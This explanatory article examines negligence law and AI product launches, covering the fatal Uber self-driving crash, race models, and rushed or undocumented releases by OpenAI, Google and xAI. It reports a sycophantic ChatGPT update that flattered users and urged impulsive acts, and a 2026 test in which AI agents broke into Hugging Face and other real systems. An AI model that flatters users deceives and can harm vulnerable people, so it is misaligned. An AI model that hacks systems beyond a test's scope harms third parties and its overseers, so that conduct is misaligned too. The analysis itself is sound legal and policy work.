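# Corporate negligence in rushing AI products to market

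## What does it mean to call an AI launch negligent?

In law, negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face accusations that they released products before knowing whether they were safe, and that nobody inside the firm was held responsible for the decision. In an early and unusually well-documented example, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018.

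### The Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the case for twenty months. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds of the drive and how Uber had organised its testing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own experimental driving system. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

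Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. It then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or move along the neighbouring lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to expect people to cross roads away from crosswalks. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, had programmed it to hold off braking for one second after detecting an emergency. They had also limited hard braking to cases where it would prevent a crash altogether, not just make one less severe. When the second ran out, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.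 The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had solved the incompatibility by the time testing resumed that December.

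The organisational findings are at least as damaging. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people and had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. In autumn 2017 the unit cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators met jaywalkers there often enough that Uber trained them for it.

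Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, had warned executives and lawyers by email five days before the crash. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Uber replied that its internal safety review had covered the information in the email, and that it would return to the road only after making key safety improvements.

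The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The contributing factors the agency listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Who answered for it

Only Vasquez, the safety driver, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because of a potential conflict of interest in Tempe's county, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the county attorney's office gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023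 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said in court that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

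No civil court ruled on Uber's conduct either. The company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, observed that the settlement avoided a possible precedent. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley (2019), in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, that the prosecutor's letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" and reveals little about civil liability in future cases. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits, so a claimant could not have given the accident report to a jury.

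### The four elements

A claimant in a negligence suit must prove four elements, each as more likely than not: duty, breach, causation and damage. Some lawyers count five because they split causation in two, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare.

Duty is easy to establish here. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given person or group, and it does not depend on a contract. Another article on Lawfare says companies owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and applies it to developing, storing and releasing AI systems. Herzberg was never Uber's customer, but any company testing cars on city streets can foresee the risk to pedestrians. Duty is harder to establish when the injury is emotional or reputational, because the law recognises only more limited duties there, and this matters a good deal for chatbots.

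Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution against which a court measures the firm's conduct. According to the AI policy organisation Fathom, liability arises only from "objectively unreasonable risk-taking". Uber could have argued that its software was experimental and everyone expected it to make mistakes, that the braking delay had an engineering reason, and that federal regulators had set no standard for automated driving and Arizona required very little. But the NTSB reasoned that a developer who expects failures must provide other safeguards to catch them. Uber had instead removed the Volvo braking and the second employee while delaying its own system's brakes. Any one of those choices might be defensible, but together they left a pedestrian's safety dependent on one bored person's attention. A court weighing the cost of each precaution against the danger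 would probably have found that hard to excuse. Miller's email would have helped to show that the danger was foreseeable.

The main dispute would have been over causation. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are closely enough linked for legal liability. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, so Uber could easily have blamed the operator, Vasquez. But an accident can have several causes, and Volvo's simulations suggest that the lack of automatic emergency braking was another. Uber's safeguards were also meant to catch distraction like Vasquez's. Decades of research show that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation, and that they get worse as the automation improves. A company that relies on a human backup can therefore hardly claim that a lapse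 in attention was unforeseeable.

The Justice Speakers Institute, a legal education group, points out that negligence law can divide fault among a developer that fails to warn, a deployer that fails to supervise and a user who relies on the system unreasonably. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did could have reduced what her family recovered. Her death plainly meets the requirement of damage.

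### Negligence and its neighbours

People often use "negligent" for any corporate conduct they find blameworthy. Lawyers distinguish several claims, and the same launch can give rise to more than one. The table gives the usual US versions, which vary by state.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove |
| --- | --- |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty, took less than reasonable care, and so caused harm |
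| Recklessness | The company knew of a serious risk, or of facts that made it obvious, and went ahead regardless |
| Intentional wrongdoing | The company meant to bring about the harm, or knew it was practically certain to follow |
| Strict product liability | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the defect caused harm |
| Consumer deception | The company made a claim or left something out in a way likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them |
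| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares, such as health or safety |

Recklessness differs from negligence mainly in what the company knew, so a document like Miller's email can be evidence of recklessness as well as foreseeability. If executives read it, understood it and kept the cars running unchanged, a claimant could argue for recklessness and for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company. Uber would surely have pointed out, though, that five days is a short time to act on an email.

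Strict liability makes a company liable for harm without proof that anyone was careless, so the argument is about the product or activity rather than the company's conduct. It would have been hard to apply in Tempe because Uber had not sold the test car to anyone. Legislators are trying to settle the question for AI more generally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would let people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings or instructions, and broken express warranties.

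Scholars disagree about whether an AI developer's liability should depend on carelessness. The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, even on people who took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the better foundation in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that general-purpose models bring benefits their developers do not capture, and that courts applying negligence take those benefits into account when deciding whether a risk was reasonable. Borrowing from product law, he would still let a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime.

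Ramakrishnan also concedes that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because whatever they find can become evidence against them. This is a serious weakness of liability, since outsiders depend on developers to discover many of these dangers. He concludes that liability after the fact is not enough and that government must also regulate before harm occurs.

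None of this law is settled. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, professors and lawyers, has been writing its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* since 2024, and its members were still discussing a draft in June 2026, according to the meeting notice. In Britain, an expert taskforce has consulted on a draft statement of English law. The draft's starting point, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*, is that an AI system has no legal personality. A claimant therefore has to sue a person or a company.

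### The steps of a release

An AI launch usually involves at least two companies: the developer, which builds the model or product, and the deployer, which uses it on customers, patients, staff or the public. Uber was both developer and deployer in Tempe. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is only a deployer, but the Illinois bill would treat it as a developer if it materially changed the tool, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the tool against its warranty.

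A release begins with training. Engineers fit a model to large amounts of data and then improve it, while a product team decides what it is for and when to ship it. In pre-deployment testing, a safety team then checks the system for dangers and failures. The distinction between testing and release can mislead. Uber called its drives on Mill Avenue tests, but for other people on the road, the product had already launched. The NTSB wrote to federal officials that manufacturers' on-road tests "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and that developers need to define what safe means before they begin.

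After testing, a company may require a sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person or body, before a product can launch. A risk officer, the executive who tracks dangers across the firm, might review the safety team's results and advise for or against launching. The chief executive usually has the final say over major products. The board of directors supervises the chief executive and has a legal duty of oversight, though it may never review an individual launch. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan and no safety manager, so nobody's sole job was to judge the risk of putting its cars on the road. Arizona did not ask for a safety application before testing began.

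At launch, the developer may open the system to everyone, admit users in stages, or publish the model for anyone to download. The deployer decides where to use it and who supervises it. Both should then monitor the system and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing privileges a week later. When the cars returned in December 2018, they drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two employees aboard and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. A new safety department worked independently of the developers, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. A developer that has published a model for download has no comparable remedy, because it cannot recall the copies.

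Companies commonly set out these arrangements in a governance framework, a written set of roles, procedures and documents by which a company says it manages risk. Having a framework doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Uber's unit lacked an overall safety plan but had written rules, including a ban on phones at the wheel and a drug-testing policy. Vasquez never took a drug test, although the policy called for one before she started work and another after the crash. Investigators ruled out her impairment as a factor. Federal guidance was weaker still, because the road safety regulator invited developers to send in safety self-assessments but did not require them or publish any evaluation of them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone. A developer could have filed one as box-ticking, which means meeting the form of a requirement without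 changing the decisions it was meant to change.

Uber's reforms after the crash changed more than paperwork, but driving a slow one-mile loop is weak evidence of whether they would have prevented another death on a faster road. The Tempe case therefore does not settle what a court would count as negligent when a company releases an AI system, how the law or a company's own rules can require a named person to sign before a launch, or whether governance frameworks reduce harm once companies adopt them.

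## Why do companies release AI products before the safety work is finished?

Safety work takes time, and a company that takes longer than its rivals may lose customers and investors to them. This pressure can push firms into launching early even when all of them would rather finish their tests.

### Two firms and a penalty

Suppose two firms are about to launch competing AI products, and each must either finish its tests or rush. The table gives invented profits, with the firm's own profit first and its rival's second.

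| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm tests** | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **Firm rushes** | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

Suppose two competing firms must each choose between testing a product and rushing it to market. If its rival tests, a firm earns 13 by rushing and 10 by testing. If its rival rushes, it earns 6 by rushing and 3 by testing. Each firm therefore earns 3 more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Some developers have written similar reasoning into their safety policies, which let them relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without such safeguards.

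A large enough penalty for rushing makes testing the better choice. The expected penalty is the amount a firm would pay multiplied by the chance that it will have to pay. Rushing then earns 13 minus the expected penalty if the rival tests, compared with 10 for testing, and 6 minus the expected penalty if the rival rushes, compared with 3 for testing. Testing earns more in both cases once the expected penalty exceeds 3. A penalty of 40 is enough if the chance of paying it is one in ten, which makes the expected penalty 4, but not if the chance is one in twenty, which makes it 2. The penalty also has to apply to both firms. If only one faces it, that firm tests and earns 3 while its rival rushes and earns 13.

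The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the people the products might injure. The table includes only the firms' profits, so a penalty just above 3 could change their choice and still be much smaller than the harm. The example also leaves out that firms can test more or less thoroughly, and that testing can save them from an expensive failure.

The two firms also compete only once, whereas AI developers launch against each other several times a year. Suppose each firm tests until the other rushes, then rushes at every later launch. The first firm to rush gains 3 now but loses 4 at each later launch, so testing is the better choice for any firm that values each launch at least 43% as much as the one before it. This works only if each firm can see whether the other has tested, so rivals as well as the public have an interest in published safety reports.

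The payoffs are open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, relying only on the order of the payoffs, then argues that this order is wrong because racing increases the risks to the racer, the prize may be smaller than it looks, and opponents become more likely to race in response. Changing a single payoff can change a firm's best choice. If rushing alone earned 9 instead of 13 in the table, a firm would test whenever it trusted its rival to test.

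### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a team can improve its chances by giving up safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. To each team, its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

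A team that trims its precautions is more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and *s* cannot exceed 1. If *μ* = 1 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

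Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams have more information. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. The risk falls when *μ* is larger, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. These percentages follow from assumed numbers and are not forecasts.

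The firms in this model cut precautions even though a disaster would hurt them too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm receives zero after a disaster, so the model assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. Harm from a chatbot or a self-driving car, however, falls mainly on users and bystanders, so the developer has even less reason of its own to be careful unless someone makes it pay for the harm.

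*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which firms deploy AI early for fear of coming second, however large the shared catastrophe they risk. Standard investment theory suggests that a large enough risk would make them wait, since waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more damaging. But in the model, a firm that waits would still suffer a disaster caused by its rival, so waiting gives little protection. The model concerns AGI and a very large prize for the winner, so applying it to an ordinary product update would be a stretch.

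### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, the model it put into ChatGPT in May 2024, looks much like the two-firm example. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. It had also set up a preparedness team to check for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o was the first big test of the team's new procedure, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal.

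Outside testers began testing early versions of GPT-4o in early March. In April a representative of the preparedness team, seeing that time would be short, agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and arranged for evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to study the results.

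Google planned to present new AI features at its developer conference on May 14. OpenAI scheduled its own launch for May 13 to draw attention away from them, according to anonymous sources in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). Lawyers at Tech Justice Law, who are suing OpenAI on behalf of a user who attempted suicide, allege that the company had planned to launch later in 2024 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the date forward. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, also allege that Altman moved the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'*. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues in 2024 that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Their sources describe the rivalry with Google but don't mention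 a plan for a later launch, so the claim that the date moved still rests on the lawsuits.

Sources differ slightly on how long teams had for testing. One told Kahn and colleagues that teams had nine days and worked 20 hours or more a day, while the Post's sources and the preparedness team's representative said they had one week. Both figures seem to describe the final round of tests, since outside testers had started in March. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers took part, and their work continued until late June. That was about six weeks after the launch, though OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

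Staff were unhappy about the process. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." Kahn and colleagues' source said safety teams begged Murati for more time. She had delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change. The team had not finished or verified all the tests, but its preliminary view was that the model was safe to launch.

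The same source said that a researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for its ability to persuade people. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and had promised not to release any model rated "high". The company replied that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely, but use on that scale is weak evidence against rare or untracked harms.

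OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Its preparedness representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team had resolved not to repeat it. The two sides agree that time was short but disagree about whether it mattered. Nobody quoted in either article says that the rush concealed a catastrophic danger, and the persuasion finding comes from one anonymous source, which the company disputes.

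Investors can create the same pressure as a rival. OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on September 12, 2024, while it was seeking up to $7 billion in new funding. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to show investors the company was still ahead and overruled teams who thought the model was not ready. Engineers were still refining the model's responses after the launch, which is normally done before release. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee responded that the release showed "rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely.

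### The update that flattered its users

Competition doesn't explain every premature launch. In April 2025 OpenAI trusted its measurements over a warning and released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions no rival or deadline.

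The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well, and users sometimes favour agreeable ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

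Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the staff testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet no pre-launch test measured it. Research on emotional reliance had not become part of the launch process either, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to its testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

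The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored, so these admissions are probably reliable. OpenAI explains less fully why it gave the user trial more weight than the testers' concerns. The trial measured whether people liked the product, and people who like a product come back to it. OpenAI's evidence and its commercial interest therefore both favored release, and a few testers' unease did not outweigh them.

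More time would not necessarily have helped. None of the tests measured sycophancy, so another month of them would probably have produced the same good results. This may also apply to the original GPT-4o launch, since the hurried preparedness tests covered catastrophic dangers, while the lawsuits over the model concern its emotional effect on users. After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

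### Shorter tests and missing reports

After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. Tech Justice Law quotes the tester as if the remark described the GPT-4o launch, but the tester made it almost a year later, about newer models.

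The number of days is a crude measure, since automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. But some dangers take time to find. The same lawyers cite a person involved in testing GPT-4 who told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

Outsiders learn about this work mainly from a system card or model card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, while promoting it as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a brief card, said in May that a more detailed report would accompany the final version, and produced a longer one in late June. A later article in Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers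 had accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay, and described Meta's card for Llama 4 as similarly thin.

OpenAI gave a different defense for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. CyberScoop reported that the company also cited its policy of concentrating on releases that might reach a new danger threshold. OpenAI had revised that policy less than a month earlier and dropped persuasion, the subject of the dispute over GPT-4o, from the risks it covered.

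Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The company said it had run internal evaluations, but it had published no report on them when Nolan (2025) covered the launch in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and the related GPT-5.4 Pro without one. An online forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking. The post traces the missing cards for Pro models back to at least o3-pro. It also says that, to the best of its writers' knowledge, nobody tested GPT-5.4 Pro for safety before release. A company may run safety tests without publishing a card, but a rival that cannot see those tests has less reason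 to delay a release until its own are finished.

Companies sometimes delay a release over safety concerns. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By late August the company had paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. The delay roughly fits the two-firm example, because a public break-in makes it riskier for a company to rush its next launch.

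### Learning from release

Developers also have a respectable reason to release a product before answering every question about it. OpenAI argues for releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them, and has cited its cautious release of an early model, GPT-2, as an example. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, accused it of rewriting that history. The general argument is still sound, since a weekend of real use exposed the flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed.

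Some faults are too rare for a small trial to find. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week. A trial with 10,000 people would almost certainly miss it, whereas a launch to 500 million would harm about 500 people in the first week. Wide release is the surest way to discover such a fault, but it also causes the most harm. A company can reduce the harm by widening access gradually, since a few million users would produce a handful of cases.

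Delay also does harm. Imagine a medical tool that would prevent 100 injuries a month, but has a fault that would cause 50 injuries before doctors noticed and corrected it. If finding the fault before release takes three months, waiting allows 300 injuries in order to prevent 50. But this calculation depends on what people would use in the meantime. ChatGPT's users already had earlier models in May 2024, so a few more weeks of testing would only have delayed the improvement.

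Releasing a product to learn from its use works best when any harm is small, reversible and quickly noticed. If an update makes a coding assistant format its answers badly, users complain and the company restores the old version. For most people, the fault in the April update was probably of this kind. But for someone in a mental health crisis, a few days of encouragement to act on impulse could do damage that a later fix would not undo.

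Releasing a product to learn from its use also works poorly for harms that develop slowly. Emotional dependence can build up over months, and a dependent user may well keep giving responses a thumbs-up. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. GPT-4o had been in use for almost a year by then, but the company still had no pre-launch test for sycophancy or emotional reliance. A developer therefore learns little from a release unless someone is collecting the right information and acting on it.

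The argument is weakest for deaths and for large-scale harms such as help with a biological weapon, because the first case may already be a disaster. It is also weak when the people at risk aren't users. Elaine Herzberg could not give Uber feedback or opt out of its test. Developers have to look for such dangers before release, and the tests that OpenAI compressed into about a week in May 2024 were meant to find the catastrophic ones.

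## How does a court decide whether a launch was careless?

Whether a company was careless to cut its tests short depends on the cost of further testing and the harm it would probably have prevented. American lawyers often compare the two using a formula from a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the judge Learned Hand (1947) compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss the accident would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless when B is less than P × L. The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour and moored in New York harbour in January 1944. A row of barges broke loose after a tug's crew worked on its lines, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed her hull, and sank. Her bargee, the employee who should have been looking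 after her, had gone ashore the day before. Had he been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time for nearby tugs to pump her out. Her owner sued for the loss, and Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner could not recover its full loss.

The same comparison works for an AI launch. Suppose a developer could test its product for another six weeks at a cost of $30 million. There is a 4% chance that the product has a dangerous defect, which would cause $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $80 million. The tests would catch 60% of such defects, preventing $48 million of expected harm. That is more than the tests cost, so skipping them is careless. If the chance of a defect is below 2.5%, the tests cost more than the expected harm they prevent,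 and the company may reasonably launch without them. At 2%, for example, they would prevent $24 million of expected harm.

The formula applies to each further precaution separately, so a company does not have to keep testing forever. After the first six weeks, a 1.6% chance of an undetected defect remains. If another six weeks at the same price would catch a quarter of those defects, that would prevent only $8 million of harm, and the company can stop testing.

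The court considers the probability of harm that a careful company would have estimated before launch. But jurors learn of the case only after somebody has been hurt, which makes a 2% risk look larger than it did at the time.

### Who supplies the numbers

The claimant has to prove carelessness, so their lawyers must find most of the numbers. Their best source is usually the company, which US courts can order to hand over test results, budgets and emails before a trial. These documents might show, for example, that its engineers put the chance of a serious defect at 4%. Each side then hires experts to interpret them. Ramakrishnan expects claimants to have trouble finding experts, because few people outside the leading developers understand the most advanced models well. Many independent testers used to work for those developers and may still own shares in them, and the testers' organisations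 depend on the developers for access to the models.

Jurors do not normally do the multiplication. Under California's standard instruction, which doesn't mention costs or probabilities, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. This is probably for the best, because nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of a new kind of defect from a 4% chance, and the answer in the example depends on the difference. The formula is more useful when the cost of a precaution and the expected harm are far apart. Uber's cameras were already filming its test drivers, for instance, so checking some of the footage would have cost very little compared with the harm of a pedestrian's death.

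Delaying a launch can also deprive people of a useful product, and that loss counts as part of the burden of testing. If users would lose $25 million in benefits during a six-week delay, the full burden rises to $55 million, more than the $48 million of harm that testing would prevent. A company might make this argument for a diagnostic tool that doctors badly need, but the argument would be much weaker for a new version of a chatbot whose users already have the old one.

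Sales lost to a rival hurt the company more than the public. Suppose a delay would hand a competitor $40 million of business. Customers would still get a product, so the public would lose much less than $40 million. If courts counted the whole sum as a burden of waiting, two companies racing to launch would both have an excuse to skip their tests.

Ramakrishnan illustrates why this weighing of benefits matters with a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it would make the model refuse far too often. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only for unjustified answers, which gives it a reason to weigh the people helped against the people hurt. But juries make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive to defend, so even a negligence rule may make developers somewhat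 too cautious.

### When no precaution would have worked

Weil, who favours strict liability for the most advanced AI, thinks this approach fails when a model behaves dangerously in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Courts applying negligence look for a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and he argues that in such cases there is none. Negligence law has a similar gap for driving. A trucker who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but a court will ask only whether he drove carefully, not whether the trip was worth the danger.

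Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge made the same point in 1951, saying that if people cannot play cricket on a particular ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In Hand's formula, the precaution is keeping the product off the market, and the burden is everything the public would lose without it.

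Courts sometimes refuse to hear claims that merely making a product was negligent, because they think such questions belong to legislators. But Ramakrishnan's argument about launches is more convincing. A launch is a single decision, made on a particular day for reasons that are often in writing, so it is much easier to judge than all the truck journeys someone makes over a lifetime. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that admitted releasing a system it could not control would risk punitive damages.

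### What the company should have foreseen

A company is careless only if it should have foreseen the risk, but it need not have foreseen the exact accident. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that a developer is responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if nobody could have predicted what the system would do, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. He finds little merit in the argument that the model's own behaviour breaks the causal link between the developer and the injury. California has since passed a law that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

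Carelessness is harder to judge when other people misuse the model. A developer can argue that it did not foresee the criminal who tricked its model into helping him. But the leading companies have warned publicly about such misuse, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect those warnings to count against them. They also expect states to disagree, as they already do about whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair or unwise to make the defendant pay for it. According to Choi, a developer's argument is strongest when somebody else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

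The reasonable developer is an imaginary person with the knowledge that people in the same job ought to have. Under Choi's approach, an unpaid hobbyist who builds models would have to meet the same standard as a paid expert, and neither could plead ignorance of a common technique. Someone who only cleans training data might be compared with an ordinary college graduate. None of them would have to use new research that few practitioners had adopted.

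### Can a whole industry be careless?

A developer accused of testing too little will probably answer that its competitors test no more. Hand rejected that kind of defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. A working radio would have brought them a storm warning, but only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left it to their crews to bring them. The court still held the tugs' owner liable. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

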